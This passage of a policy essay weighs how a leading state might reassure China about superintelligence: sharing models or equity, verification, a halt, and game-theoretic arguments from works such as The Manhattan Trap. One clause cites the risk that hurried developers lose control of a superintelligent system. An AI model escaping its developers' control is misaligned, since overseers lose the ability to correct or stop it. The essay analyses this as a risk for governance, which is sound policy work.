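The plan offers China much less security. China could join and buy a stake, but not as a founder. If it stayed out and stopped its frontier training, it would get cheap, restricted access to the models, trade in AI products, a small share of the equity and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate its sovereignty. That promise could be doubted for the same reasons as an American one. The project would also pay for training runs three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, so that it could slow down at dangerous moments. Beijing could see this as the bid for dominance it already fears.

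Aschenbrenner's offer has the worst timing. He would wait until the United States was clearly winning, then promise China and other adversaries non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits if they accepted limits on the spread of AI. He thinks they would have to agree, and that the offer would discourage a last attempt to sabotage the winner. But they would have to hold back while they still had the power to interfere, in return for a promise from a country that would soon be able to ignore them. An earlier offer, with something handed over up front, would require the United States to give up more but would be much easier to believe.

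### Can rivals trust the leader, and is sharing safe?

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that no state can trust a rival not to use superintelligence against it. Patell and Guest reply that Hendrycks and Khoja do not consider whether a state could build such trust deliberately. Hendrycks and Khoja are right about verbal promises and sunk costs, which an aggressive state can use to feign restraint. Their argument is much weaker when the leader places chips on foreign soil, because the state holding them can act whether or not it trusts the leader. A rival also doesn't need complete trust, only a belief that waiting is less dangerous than war. The MAIM proposal itself relies on something similar, since a leader that leaves its data centres exposed, as the proposal recommends, gives its rivals leverage over it.

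The other main objection is that sharing spreads danger. Wider access to capable models increases the number of people who might use them to make biological weapons, and developers with more competitors may test less. Dennis and colleagues also cite models of AI races in which technology transfers bring a lagging state close enough to winning that it joins a race it would otherwise have avoided.

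The danger depends on what the leader shares. Money and narrow tools for farming or medicine carry little risk. Providers can monitor how customers use a model online, and cloud companies can check whether someone is using shared computing power to train a dangerous system. But a provider that can block a terrorist can also block a government it has quarrelled with. A recipient that has downloaded a model's weights can't be cut off, but nobody can recall the weights after a misuse. A leading state will therefore find it hard to make access to its most dangerous models both safe and irrevocable. It could instead give up control of other valuable assets, such as cash, shares in companies or chips in another country.

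### Not building superintelligence

The leader could also avoid the problem by never acquiring the power that others fear. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China made a Manhattan Project for AGI its top recommendation. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* replies that the first Manhattan Project led to an arms race, and that Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even.

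*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence is extremely dangerous if the assumptions behind it are true. Those assumptions are that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states care most about survival. Under them, a rival has a strong reason to attack before it loses, developers in a hurry may lose control of the system, and a government that wins may become too powerful for its own democracy to restrain. The paper concludes that the two powers face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back as long as the other does, and not a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does.

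Whether a state should hold back or race can depend on small changes in what its leaders value. In the game by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, mutual restraint and racing alone are worth the same, so a state should hold back only if it is certain that the other will. If mutual restraint were worth 4 instead of 3, a state should hold back whenever it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. *The Selfish Moratorium*, which summarises a 2026 paper on the same question, also finds that a moratorium can serve a state's own interest under specific conditions, but leaves open whether those conditions hold today. Leaders might also value victory more than their citizens do, which would make racing more attractive.

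Verification could give other states more confidence in such promises. According to a summary of *The Manhattan Trap*, inspectors could easily tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI, and the project would not be part of the ordinary economy. That looks doubtful now, since the companies pursuing superintelligence also sell models to millions of customers and use the same chips to train for both purposes. A draft agreement by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, which the United States and China would lead, avoids much of this difficulty by limiting the scale of training whatever its purpose. It would let everyone keep using current, safe AI but would also restrict dangerous research, which is harder to detect than a large data centre.

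Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as low under a halt and high under an American national project. These are their own judgements, and MIRI, where they work, campaigns for a halt. More cautiously, they propose that governments build the ability to halt before they agree on whether to use it. That would mean tracking chips, monitoring large training runs and planning for emergencies. A rival would need many of the same tools to check an American foreclosure guarantee.

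A halt would also raise the question of who gives up what first, which divided Washington and Moscow in 1946. If the United States and China stopped on the same day, the American lead of several months would remain but could no longer grow through larger training runs. China would have to accept second place, and American companies would have to give up the prize they are spending hundreds of billions of dollars to win.
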